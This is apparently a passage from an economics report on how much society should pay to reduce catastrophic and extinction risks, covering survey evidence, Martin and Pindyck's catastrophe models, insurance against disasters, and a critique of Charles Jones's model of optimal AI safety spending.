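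They believe that longtermists would lose little by this, since the best ways to prevent extinction also save people alive today, and later measures reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus escapes and a 10% chance that it then ends humanity, for a total risk of 1%. Halving the chance of escape lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the chance that an escaped virus ends humanity lowers it by only another 0.25. These numbers are invented, and returns might fall more slowly for AI if making it safe required something very expensive.

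Some measures, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would spend as much on these as citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If each American paid $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year. Counting concern for a neighbour who also pays the tax can double-count altruism, but counting concern for future generations doesn't, because they won't pay for these measures.

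Longtermism may not demand excessive spending, since someone can think it uniquely terrible for one generation to end humanity, and worth a great deal of extra effort to prevent, without thinking prevention worth any price. Cost-benefit analysis may also be a poor way to win support, since it persuades officials who have to apply it but bores most voters. Shulman and Thornley can accept this, because their rule limits what governments should fund and leaves longtermists free to make moral arguments in public.

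### What people say they would pay

No good survey seems to have asked people what they would personally pay for a stated reduction in extinction or AI risk. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues came closest in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). In July 2022 they asked 185 Americans, recruited online, what percentage of global income is spent on reducing the risks of human extinction and what percentage should be. The median answers were 2% and 11%.

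Eleven per cent of global income is more than $10 trillion a year, compared with $40 billion a year for Shulman and Thornley's package. If respondents meant their answers, voters would accept far more spending than a cost-benefit test requires. But the question left out taxes, what the money would achieve and what else it could buy.

People give preventing extinction a lower priority when they have to rank it against other issues. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 183 Americans on average considered funding work against extinction more important than funding areas such as education and health care. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans in 2024 to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

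People's answers also don't follow from the risks they perceive. The median American in the 2022 survey put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% to become society's highest priority. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of 1,000 Americans about a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction they required from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no higher priority against other issues. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in weighing probabilities against consequences didn't raise its priority either.

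Even asking people about their own money might not reveal what they would pay to reduce a risk. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* reports a survey that asked people what they would pay to deal with each of 16 threats to health or the environment. The average amounts closely tracked simple ratings of each threat's importance, which suggests that people were expressing an attitude in dollars rather than reporting a price.

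## Avoiding catastrophe as insurance paid out of consumption

A household pays an insurer a little every year so that a fire won't ruin it. Some economists value preventing disasters in a similar way, as a tax on consumption that people would pay every year, forever, to eliminate a danger. Unlike an insurance premium, the tax buys prevention rather than a payout. Growiec and Prettner calculate a permanent payment of this kind for AI. The method can also compare several dangers at once.

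### The price of one danger

Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, start with an economy in which consumption grows steadily until a disaster strikes. Disasters arrive at random, on average λ times a year. Each one permanently destroys a random share of consumption, after which growth resumes from the lower level, and the same kind of disaster can strike again. Willingness to pay is the share w of consumption that people could give up, now and forever, and be exactly as well off as if they kept the money and lived with the danger. For a standard distribution of losses, it is

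w = 1 − [1 − λ(γ − 1) / (ρ(β − γ + 1))]^(1/(γ−1))

where γ is relative risk aversion and β sets the size of the losses, so that the average disaster destroys 1/(β + 1) of consumption. The term ρ equals r + g(γ − 1), where r is the discount rate on welfare and g is the growth rate.

One of their examples is a "mega-virus" that strikes once every 50 years on average and does damage equivalent to losing a sixth of consumption. With γ at 2 and both r and g at 2%, ρ is 0.04 and w is 0.02/(0.04 × 4), or 12.5%. The average loss is only a third of 1% of consumption a year, but w is much higher because the losses are permanent and accumulate. If the virus could strike only once, which is closer to the case of extinction, people would pay 7.7%.

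With the same γ, r and g, the formula works only if disasters that destroy an average of 40% of consumption occur less than once every 50 years. At a frequency of once every 50 years, willingness to pay reaches 100% of consumption.

### Averting three catastrophes out of five

Suppose society faces five catastrophes, and averting each is worth more than it costs. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should avert all five, but Martin and Pindyck show that it may be right to avert only three. Their rule gives this result if, for example, γ is 2, averting each catastrophe costs 20% of consumption, and averting any one of them while the other four remain is worth 40% of consumption.

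| Catastrophes averted | Worth of averting the last one, as a share of remaining consumption | Cost, as a share of remaining consumption | Total gain, as a permanent rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 29% | 20% | 49% |
| 3 | 22% | 20% | 54% |
| 4 | 18% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 15% | 20% | 42% |

The fourth catastrophe is worth averting by itself, but not once society has averted three others. When γ is above 1, losing a given percentage of consumption hurts poor people more than rich people. The other dangers make people poorer on average, so removing them makes the future richer and this danger less serious. When γ is exactly 1, this effect disappears, and society should avert every catastrophe for which the benefit of averting it exceeds the cost.

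Martin and Pindyck summarise their rule as benefits that add and costs that multiply. If w is the worth of averting a catastrophe by itself and τ is the tax that pays for it, let

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should avert the set of catastrophes that maximises (1 + the sum of the Bs) divided by the product of the (1 + K)s. In the example, each catastrophe has a B of 0.667 and a K of 0.25. Averting three gives 3/1.95, or 1.54, and averting five gives 4.33/3.05, or 1.42, which correspond to the gains of 54% and 42% in the table.

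Starting with the most valuable project can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, averting one catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half, while averting either of two others costs 20% and is worth 37.5%. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, for a gain of 33%. Averting all three gives 37%. The best choice is to avert only the two smaller ones, which gives 41%.

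Part of the oddity comes from assuming that society must avert a catastrophe completely or not at all. If society could pay for any fraction of a project, with each further step costing the same share of remaining consumption, it would avert the two smaller catastrophes and remove about 27% of the risk of the first. Spending on AI safety can be divided in this way, so a high total cost is no reason to spend nothing. The first part of a reduction is also worth the most. If removing a whole danger is worth 40% of consumption and γ is 2, removing half of it is worth 25%.

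Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers, using rough figures that they call speculative.

| Danger | Expected number per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, γ = 2 | Willingness to pay, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
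| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Averting each catastrophe on its own is worth more than it costs. With risk aversion (γ) at 2, however, society should leave out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With γ at 4, it should leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes, but avert climate catastrophe, because higher risk aversion gives more weight to rare but very large losses.

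The presence of other dangers accounts for much of these values. *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) estimates that if the mega-virus were the only danger, people would pay 12.5% of consumption to remove it with γ at 2 and 14.5% with γ at 4. With the other six dangers present, the figure for γ at 4 more than doubles, to 30.9%.

Still, averting too many dangers is a small mistake in this example. With γ at 2, averting all seven instead of the best five is as bad as losing about 1% of consumption, whereas averting none is as bad as losing 22%. Interdependence is a good reason to compare projects with one another, but it doesn't justify neglecting all of them.

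### Turning deaths into lost consumption

This first model can't be used to value extinction. If we treat extinction as the loss of all consumption, the welfare formula makes it infinitely bad when γ is 1 or more. The model then implies that people would give up everything they have to remove even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it.

Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, solve this by using the VSL to say how bad a death is. They set it at seven times lifetime consumption, about $11 million for an American in 2017. A catastrophe that kills a share f of the population is then as bad as one that leaves everyone alive but permanently cuts their consumption by

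1 − [1 + (γ − 1) × 7f]^(1/(1−γ))

This has the same form as the correction Hall and colleagues applied to Covid-19, but it measures losses in lifetimes instead of years. When γ is 2, a pandemic that kills 5% of people is as bad as permanently cutting everyone's consumption by 26%, and one that kills everyone is as bad as permanently cutting it by 87.5%.

They then calculate what people would pay to eliminate pandemics, with γ at 3 and a discount rate of 5%. In their low-risk case, a pandemic comes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population, as the 1918 influenza did in the United States. People would permanently give up around 10% of consumption to prevent such pandemics, or 18% if pandemics came twice as often. About a third of each figure comes from the threat of economic crises, which would leave people poorer and so make pandemics more harmful in this model.

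The result depends heavily on the VSL. Martin and Pindyck accept that adding up VSLs overstates what a society would pay. For all Americans, the total would be about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. But even with a VSL of two or three times lifetime consumption, they find that people would pay 4–9% of consumption to avoid pandemics. For the United States in 2018, that was $0.5–1.3 trillion a year, while the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion.

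Martin and Pindyck note that several studies put the cost of greatly reducing pandemic risk well below these sums. The studies also conclude that governments should spend far more than they do.

The method suits extinction less well than pandemics. Martin and Pindyck justify using the VSL by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying, which isn't true of AI if the probability of doom is 10% or more. They also assume that a dead person's wealth still does some good, because heirs or the state receive it. After extinction neither would exist, so the 87.5% figure is probably too low.

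### What share prices reveal about disasters

The inputs to these calculations are partly guesses. Pindyck and Wang (2013), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, try to infer them from financial and economic data instead. Shares lose value in a disaster, so investors who fear disasters demand a higher return on shares than on safe bonds. Pindyck and Wang look for the frequency and size of disasters that best fit share returns, safe interest rates, consumption, investment and output.

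Martin and Pindyck report that a shock occurs every 1.4 years on average, with a mean loss of about 4%. On the fitted curve, a shock above 10% occurs about once in 16 years. People would accept a permanent tax of 15% of consumption to eliminate all shocks above 10%, and 30% to eliminate all those above 5%.

These estimates cover recessions, slumps and wars, and can't be extended to anything much worse. The same curve implies that a shock destroys more than half of consumption about once in 13 million years. In an earlier version of the paper, Pindyck and Wang put the chance of a shock at about 1.5% a year and the average loss at about 30%. If those losses follow the same kind of curve, a loss of more than half occurs about once in 340 years, which is nearly 40,000 times as often. History contains too few disasters of that size to show which estimate is closer.

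### Other dangers alongside AI

Other large dangers make removing the risk of a pandemic more valuable. The same is true for an AI disaster that destroys wealth but leaves people alive, as long as γ is above 1. For extinction, it depends on how the model values a life.

In Martin and Pindyck's model, the welfare lost when someone dies is proportional to c^(1−γ), where c is consumption, so a death counts for more when people are poorer. With γ at 2, a permanent 25% fall in consumption makes each death a third worse. In Jones's formula for welfare, the same fall lowers the value of a year of life from 6 to 5.67, so a death does slightly less harm. Jones's formula seems better for extinction, since it is hard to see why humanity's survival should matter more because people will be poorer. With his formula, the threat of economic crises slightly reduces what people would pay to prevent extinction.

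Other extinction risks reduce it further, as the volcano did for the town with the dam. The risk from AI likewise reduces the value of other safety projects. If AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity before a flood barrier is of any use, the barrier is worth 10% less. Removing the danger from AI would raise the barrier's value by about 11%. In Martin and Pindyck's model, averting one catastrophe makes it less worthwhile to avert the next, but averting extinction makes every later safety project more worthwhile.

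Paying for AI safety also wouldn't leave much less for other projects. A tax of 1% of consumption makes a dollar only about 2% more valuable when γ is 2. Some spending might also reduce two dangers at once. Martin and Pindyck treat nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism as a single catastrophe if the same policy prevents both, so society pays once for both benefits. Safeguards that stop an AI system from helping terrorists design a virus would be a similar case.

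### Why nobody can insure against extinction

Ordinary insurance takes money from people when they are doing well and gives it to them when they are not. After extinction, there is nobody to receive the money. A policy that pays $1 trillion if humanity dies out is therefore worth nothing to the buyer, and an insurer could sell it for a dollar without taking any risk. This means the price of such a policy couldn't be used to estimate the chance of extinction.

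Insurance against smaller AI disasters is possible, and its terms are some evidence of what insurers expect, but they are easy to misread. An insurer that excludes AI from its liability policies may think large claims are likely, or it may just lack the record of past losses it needs to set a price. Or it may worry that thousands of customers use the same AI model and would all claim at once, which is harder to cope with than the same number of separate claims.

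Liability insurance usually has a payout limit. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for up to $10 million of cover. If the insurer expects to make a profit, it must think the chance of paying out the full amount is below 1% a year. The price doesn't reflect how far the damage could exceed that limit, because the insurer pays $10 million whether the harm comes to $10 million or $10 trillion. The company has little reason to buy more cover, since it can't lose more than it owns.

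Catastrophe bonds could reveal more about how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. Investors who buy one receive extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Suppose an AI catastrophe bond pays six percentage points a year more than a safe bond. Investors who cared only about their average return would buy it if they thought the yearly chance of losing their money was below about 6%. But a disaster large enough to trigger the bond might also reduce their consumption by 20%, which would make each lost dollar worth 1.56 times as much if γ is 2. They would then buy the bond only if they thought the chance was below about 3.8%. Even a well-designed bond could measure only the risk of disasters that investors would survive and that would leave courts working and money valuable.

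## Jones's model of the optimal safety budget

Wages and share prices can help show what removing a danger is worth, but setting a budget also requires specifying how much each amount of spending reduces the danger. Jones does this for AI in his 2025 paper, using a model simple enough to solve by hand.

### The choice

One person, who stands for the whole population, has an income y. She can consume it or spend part of it, x, on making AI safer. After T years AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or stops being a threat. If she survives, she consumes all her income for the rest of her life. She chooses x to make

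u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

as large as possible. The first term is her welfare from consumption before the danger arrives. In the second, V is the welfare of the rest of her life, which she multiplies by her chance of living to enjoy it and by the discount factor β. Her income may be growing fast because of AI, but the model takes that growth as given, so safety spending doesn't slow it down.

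Because one person stands for everybody in the model, it gives the budget people would choose together, which is larger than the one a government or company would choose alone. Jones doesn't say who would spend the money. In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of his paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) suggests that each national government could spend on behalf of its own citizens, in proportion to the country's GDP.

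At the best budget, the welfare that one more dollar would buy as consumption equals the welfare it would protect by lowering the risk:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

Let s be the share of income that goes on safety. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing both by u′(c) · c turns the condition into

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The left side is safety spending divided by consumption. Effectiveness is −δ′(x) · x / δ(x), the percentage by which the extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Risk is the probability of extinction at that level of spending. The value of life is βV / (u′(c) · c), the value of the rest of a person's life expressed in years of her present consumption.

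### A rough estimate

Jones first puts round numbers into this formula. A life worth $10 million, divided by American consumption of $56,000 per person, is worth about 180 years of consumption. He takes the risk to be 1%. He also thinks it plausible that spending 1% more would lower the probability of extinction by at least 0.01% of itself, for example from 1% to 0.9999%, which makes effectiveness 0.01. Then

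0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

The 180 is based on the official value of a statistical life, but the 0.01 is only a guess. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Jones reached the same 1.8% with an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal" in a January 2025 draft, but had softened this to "could be optimal" by March.

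A better guess at effectiveness wouldn't fix the formula, because effectiveness depends on how much people already spend. If they spend almost nothing, 1% more is also almost nothing and hardly changes the risk, however good the safety work is. The formula uses the effectiveness at the best budget, which nobody knows before finding that budget. Jones therefore has to specify how the risk responds to every level of spending.

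### How much risk the money removes

His risk function is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the baseline risk, the probability of extinction if nobody spends anything. The mitigable share, φ (phi), is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could remove. N is the number of people and each spends x, so total spending is Nx. α (alpha) sets how quickly spending reduces the risk. The first term is the risk that no amount of money can remove. In the second, exp(−αNx) is the fraction of the mitigable risk that remains, which starts at 1 and falls towards zero as spending rises.

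Few people have an intuition about α, so Jones replaces it with ξ (xi), the fraction of the mitigable risk that would disappear if a country spent one full year's GDP on safety. His baseline value for both φ and ξ is one half. With those values and a baseline risk of 1%, the function gives these results.

| Total spending | Remaining risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| One year's GDP | 0.75% |
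| Two years' GDP | 0.625% |
| Three years' GDP | 0.5625% |
| Unlimited | 0.5% |

This is like the dam that engineers could strengthen in stages, with each stage halving the remaining risk. Here each stage costs a year's output, and half of the original risk remains however much is spent.

A country can spread the spending over the years before the danger arrives. If it spends a share s of GDP every year for T years, it spends sT years' GDP in total, and the fraction of the mitigable risk that remains is (1 − ξ)^(sT). Jones sets both N and y to 1, so x equals s. This makes αN equal to −T · ln(1 − ξ), which at the baseline is 10 × 0.693 = 6.93.

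### The baseline values

| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
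| Relative risk aversion (γ) | 2 | fixed |
| Yearly discount rate | 1% | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | none | fixed |

Jones describes the 1% risk as relatively conservative. He also considers $10 million conservative, because it leaves out anything AI might add to the value of being alive, such as a longer life. He gives no evidence for the two figures of 50%, but tries nearly every possible value to account for the uncertainty. Jones ended his July 2025 talk with a list of open questions, including what evidence there is that such spending works.

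The value of life in the equation needs two adjustments. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives in ten years, which reduces the value from 180 years of consumption to 135. Discounting over those ten years at 1% a year reduces it to 122. The model also treats GDP and consumption as equal.

### Solving the baseline

With γ at 2, the value of another dollar is 1/(1 − s)². The risk function gives −δ′(x) = αN · φδ₀ · exp(−αNx). Putting both into the condition for the best budget and rearranging gives

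exp(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − s)²

The numbers on the right multiply to 4.23. Taking logarithms of both sides,

6.93s − 2 ln(1 − s) = ln(4.23) = 1.44

The equation can't be solved for s directly, but trial and error works. At s = 10% the left side is 0.90, which is too low, and at 20% it is 1.83, which is too high. At 15.8% it is 1.44, which equals the right side. The best budget is therefore 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Spending that much removes two-thirds of the mitigable risk and lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

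Each term on the left side lowers the budget for a different reason. The 6.93s term reflects that each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. The −2 ln(1 − s) term reflects that people value each remaining dollar more as they give up consumption, and without it the budget would be 20.8%. Changing γ has only a moderate effect, since the budget is 17.9% if γ is 1 and 14.2% if it is 3.

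The result, 15.8%, is almost nine times the rough estimate of 1.8%, and the whole increase comes from effectiveness. At the best budget, spending 1% more lowers the extinction risk by 0.275% of its current level, against 0.01% in the rough estimate. The other two factors are smaller than before, with a remaining risk of 0.67% and a value of life of 103 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.19, which is the 15.8% spent on safety divided by the 84.2% consumed. Someone who accepts 1.8% as a cautious minimum could therefore agree with someone who accepts 15.8% about both the danger and the value of life.

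However, the equation understates the cost of safety spending, because it measures the value of life in single years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, while removing the whole mitigable risk is worth only 0.5 × 1% × 122, or 61% of a year's GDP. A correct budget can't exceed this willingness to pay. All the results below are in the paper's own units and share this problem.

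### When the answer is zero

Jones also gives an approximation that shows what drives the budget:

s ≈ WTP − 1/(ξT)

WTP is the willingness to pay to remove all of the mitigable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP. At the baseline, the approximation gives 60% − 20% = 40% with rounded numbers. Jones rejects it there because the exact answer is 15.8%. The approximation works only for small budgets. With a baseline risk of 0.5%, it gives 30% − 20% = 10%, compared with an exact answer of 8.3%.

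Setting the approximation to zero shows that it is best to spend nothing when ξT × WTP is below 1. At the baseline, this product is 5 × 0.6, or 3. If spending could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if a year's GDP did only a fifth as much good, the product would be 0.6, and the first dollar spent on safety would bring less than a dollar of benefit. Spending nothing is also best if the baseline risk is 0.1%.

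The exact equation shows where the budget starts and how fast it rises. Each row of this table changes one value and keeps the others at the baseline.

| Value changed | Spend nothing below | Spend 1% of GDP at | Spend 5% of GDP at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 0.24% | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| Share that spending can remove | 11.8% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| Fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes | 15.1% | 15.6% | 18.2% |
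| Value of a life | $2.4 million | $2.6 million | $3.7 million |

The point at which society should spend nothing is very close to the point at which it should spend 1% of GDP. Jones noticed the same thing when he plotted the combinations of values that justify spending at least 0.5% of GDP and found that the plot for spending anything at all looked "extremely similar". So in this model, the claim that society should spend at least 1% of GDP is only slightly stronger than the claim that it should spend something.

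Governments sometimes act as if a life were worth less than the $2.4 million threshold. Chevalier estimates that the American asteroid defence programme, which cost at most $3 billion, reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by about 12 in a million. With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $750,000 each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, since his 40-year-old will have lost a quarter of her remaining years after ten years. The asteroid spending therefore implies that lives are worth about a tenth of what Jones assumes, and at that value his equation would give an AI safety budget of zero.

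Chevalier's estimate is rough, and it measures what the government spent, which may be much less than Americans would be willing to pay. In a survey she cites, only 9% of Americans thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that voters may find it hard to judge tiny probabilities, and that each country may leave the work to others. Both would make governments spend too little. The $750,000 figure is therefore weak evidence against using the ordinary value of a statistical life, and better evidence that a government might not adopt Jones's budget even if that budget were right.

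### Changing one value at a time

Jones solves the model again with one value changed in each case.

| Case | Best budget, share of GDP | Remaining extinction risk | Share of mitigable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Baseline risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Baseline risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| Spending can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
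| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the mitigable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 75% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |

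The budgets run from 5.9% to 23.2%, but giving some weight to future generations raises the baseline to 29.5%. Halving either Jones's figure for the risk or the official value of life gives 8.3%, because the equation uses only the product of the two.

Making safety spending either more or less effective lowers the optimal budget, as with the dam. But the remaining risk is 0.57% if spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the mitigable risk, and 0.93% if it would remove only 20%. A small budget may therefore mean either that the problem is nearly solved or that money doesn't help much.

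When the danger is further away, society spends less each year but more in total. It spends about 0.85 of a year's GDP if the danger is five years away and about two years' GDP if it is twenty years away. A longer wait also lowers the value of survival, which partly offsets the effect of having more time, since the 40-year-old has only 20 years left to protect after a 20-year wait.

Jones emphasises that the budget stays above 5% of GDP in every case, but each case makes only one assumption less favourable to spending. With a baseline risk of 0.5%, the equation gives an optimal budget of zero if spending can remove only 20% of the risk, or if spending a year's GDP removes only 20% of the mitigable part. Neither combination is extreme, and somebody who doubts that AI is very dangerous may well also doubt that money would help.

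### Ten million draws

Jones runs 10 million simulations to allow for several values being wrong at once. Each simulation draws the risk, the two effectiveness figures, the value of life and the time until the danger at random from the ranges above, with every value in a range equally likely. He then runs the simulations again with a baseline risk of up to 10%. The average baseline risk in this second set is 5%, which is also the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers that he cites.

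| Result | Risk between 0% and 2% | Risk between 0% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average best budget | 8.1% of GDP | 20.7% of GDP |
| Median best budget | 6.4% | 18.9% |
| Draws in which the best budget is zero | 33.1% | 12.8% |
| Draws in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 86.5% |

In the first set, only 1.8% of the draws fall between zero and 1% of GDP, as expected given how close the two thresholds are. The average budget is about half the baseline of 15.8%, even though the baseline parameter values are at or near the middle of their ranges. Unfavorable values for several parameters can reduce the budget to zero, while increasingly favorable values raise it by less and less.

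The 33.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose and on his decision to treat every value within them as equally likely, so it isn't the probability that society should spend nothing. With a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%, about 12% of the draws fall below the 0.24% at which the baseline budget reaches zero. The same model would produce a budget of zero more often if Jones had treated a very small risk as more likely than a 2% risk, and less often if he had treated safety research as almost certain to achieve something.

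The 8.1% figure is the average budget of 10 million hypothetical societies that each know how dangerous AI is and how well spending works. It isn't quite a recommendation, because a real society has to choose one budget before it knows these things. Under Jones's equations, the single budget that does best on average across the first set of ranges is about 10.5% of GDP. Society would waste money in the third of cases where it should have spent nothing, but it would lose more by spending too little in the cases where the risk is high and the spending works.

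Uncertainty about whether safety spending will work is therefore a poor reason to wait. Under these assumptions, the optimal budget stays above the average even with a one-in-three chance that the money is wasted. But this conclusion depends on the chance that spending works well, which Jones assumes rather than estimates in the simulations.

### How Jones states the result

The paper has since appeared as a chapter in an academic book. The chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), keeps the main conclusion about spending at least 1% of GDP. Its abstract changes the time frame for the danger from "the next decade" to "the next decade or two". In the model, moving the danger from ten years away to twenty lowers the baseline budget from 15.8% to 10.2%.

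In January 2026 Jones told Stanford's business school that he thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP (more than $310 billion a year) on AI safety, and in some scenarios more than 20% (Gilson, 2026). He said he couldn't give an exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Gilson also reports that the best budget was zero in about a third of the simulations, so the 1% minimum can't apply to every scenario.

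Jones wrote the paper before he took leave from Stanford to work at the AI company Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, a September 2026 article that uses his framework.

In talks, Jones often asks for less than his model recommends. In his May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he describes spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion, on safety as "easy to justify". In the model, spending less than the optimal budget is still worthwhile, unless the optimal budget is zero. But if the risk is so low, or the spending so ineffective, that spending 1% of GDP would be a mistake, then spending $100 billion would almost always be a mistake too, though it would waste only a third as much money.

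## Testing the model's costs and its assumption that spending works

In Jones's baseline, society spends a total of about 1.6 years' GDP to lower the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point. That reduction is worth only about 0.4 of a year's consumption, so society pays nearly four times what it is worth. An optimal budget shouldn't cost more than its benefits are worth, but this one does because the model counts years inconsistently.

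### One year's cost for ten years' safety

In Jones's model, the period before the danger arrives lasts ten years. In a footnote, Jones sets one year's GDP equal to a tenth of the income in that period, so the model's unit of income is ten years' income. But he values a life at 180 units, which is right only if a unit is one year's income. If a unit is ten years' income, a life is worth 18 units. The mistake overstates the value of survival relative to the cost of safety by a factor of ten.

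In his introduction, Jones avoids this mistake by spreading the $100,000 payment over the years before the danger arrives. Over ten years, that means paying about 12% of GDP per person each year to remove the whole 1% risk. Under the model's baseline, society should spend 15.8% a year to remove a third of that risk.

Even if the 15.8% is read as a single year's spending, the cost exceeds the benefit. The spending would cost 0.16 of a year's consumption and remove only about a tenth of the mitigable risk, a reduction worth 0.06 of a year's consumption.

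Rapid growth makes safety spending more worthwhile, but not enough for the first dollar to break even. If AI raised incomes by 10% a year, giving up a fixed share of income would hurt less as people grew richer, and survivors would have better lives. At the baseline, the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety once all ten years count as a cost. Growth at 10% raises this to 79 cents at most. To break even, someone who reached 50 would also need to live about 38 more years instead of 30, or about 71 more without the growth.

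This objection follows from the paper's own numbers and doesn't come from a published critique. Jones used the same treatment in his January 2025 draft and in slides from August 2025. The abstract of the published chapter keeps the claim about 1% of GDP, and Jones repeated that claim in January 2026. Neither Chevalier's published comment nor a discussion of the paper by Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, mentions the problem. Jones may have an answer that he hasn't published.

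The 10% of consumption in *The Economics of p(doom)* doesn't depend on this mistake, because society pays it every year.

### The corrected budget

Counting all ten years multiplies the cost side of Jones's condition by T, the number of years before the danger:

T · u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

With the baseline values, this becomes

exp(6.93s) = 0.423 × (1 − s)²

No budget satisfies this equation, because the left side is never below 1 and the right side is never above 0.423. The best budget is zero, since even the first dollar costs more than the benefit it brings. For the best budget to return to 15.8%, the baseline risk would have to be 10% instead of 1%.

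The rule for spending nothing also becomes simpler. Spending is worthless at the margin when

−ln(1 − ξ) × WTP < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the mitigable risk that one year's GDP removes, and WTP is what removing all of that risk is worth, in years of GDP. At the baseline, the two factors are 0.69 and 0.61, and their product is the 42 cents. T appears in the rule only through WTP, because a longer wait adds to the cost and the effect in the same proportion.

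| Value changed, with the others at the baseline | Spend nothing below, as printed | Spend nothing below, with ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Share that spending can remove | 11.8% | zero even at 100% |
| Fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes | 15% | 81% |
| Value of a life | $2.4 million | $24 million |

When ten years of costs are counted, the best budget falls to zero in eleven of the twelve cases that Jones solved. The exception is the case in which people give some weight to future generations, where the budget drops from 29.5% to about 4.9%. The selfish argument, which Jones stresses because it relies on so few ethical assumptions, therefore fails.

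The simulation results change just as much. With a baseline risk between 0% and 2%, the best budget is zero in roughly 85% of draws instead of 33%, and spending 1% of GDP is justified in only about one draw in eight. If a society had to choose a single budget for that whole range, it would choose zero, because its first dollar would bring about 50 cents of benefit on average. With a risk of up to 10%, the best budget is zero in about half the draws and at least 1% of GDP in about half.

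Jones's rough estimate of 1.8% of GDP falls to about 0.18% a year, or $56 billion for the United States. That is still a large sum, but less than the $100 billion Jones calls easy to justify.

In 2002, Gordon and Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on information security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to controls on AI agents. The same limit holds for Jones's risk function. If k is the value that the first dollar buys, the best total budget is at most WTP × ln(k)/k, and ln(k)/k is never greater than 0.37. With a mitigable risk worth 0.61 of a year's GDP, no technology could justify spending more than about 0.22 of a year's GDP, or a little over 2% a year for ten years. Justifying even 1% a year would require a technology so effective that spending one year's GDP on it would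 remove 87% of the mitigable risk.

### Why the best budget can be exactly zero

Zero is an odd result for optimal spending against a 1% chance that everyone dies, because someone could presumably find a few cheap ways to reduce the risk. Jones's risk function rules out such measures because it derives the value of the first dollar from what an enormous sum would achieve.

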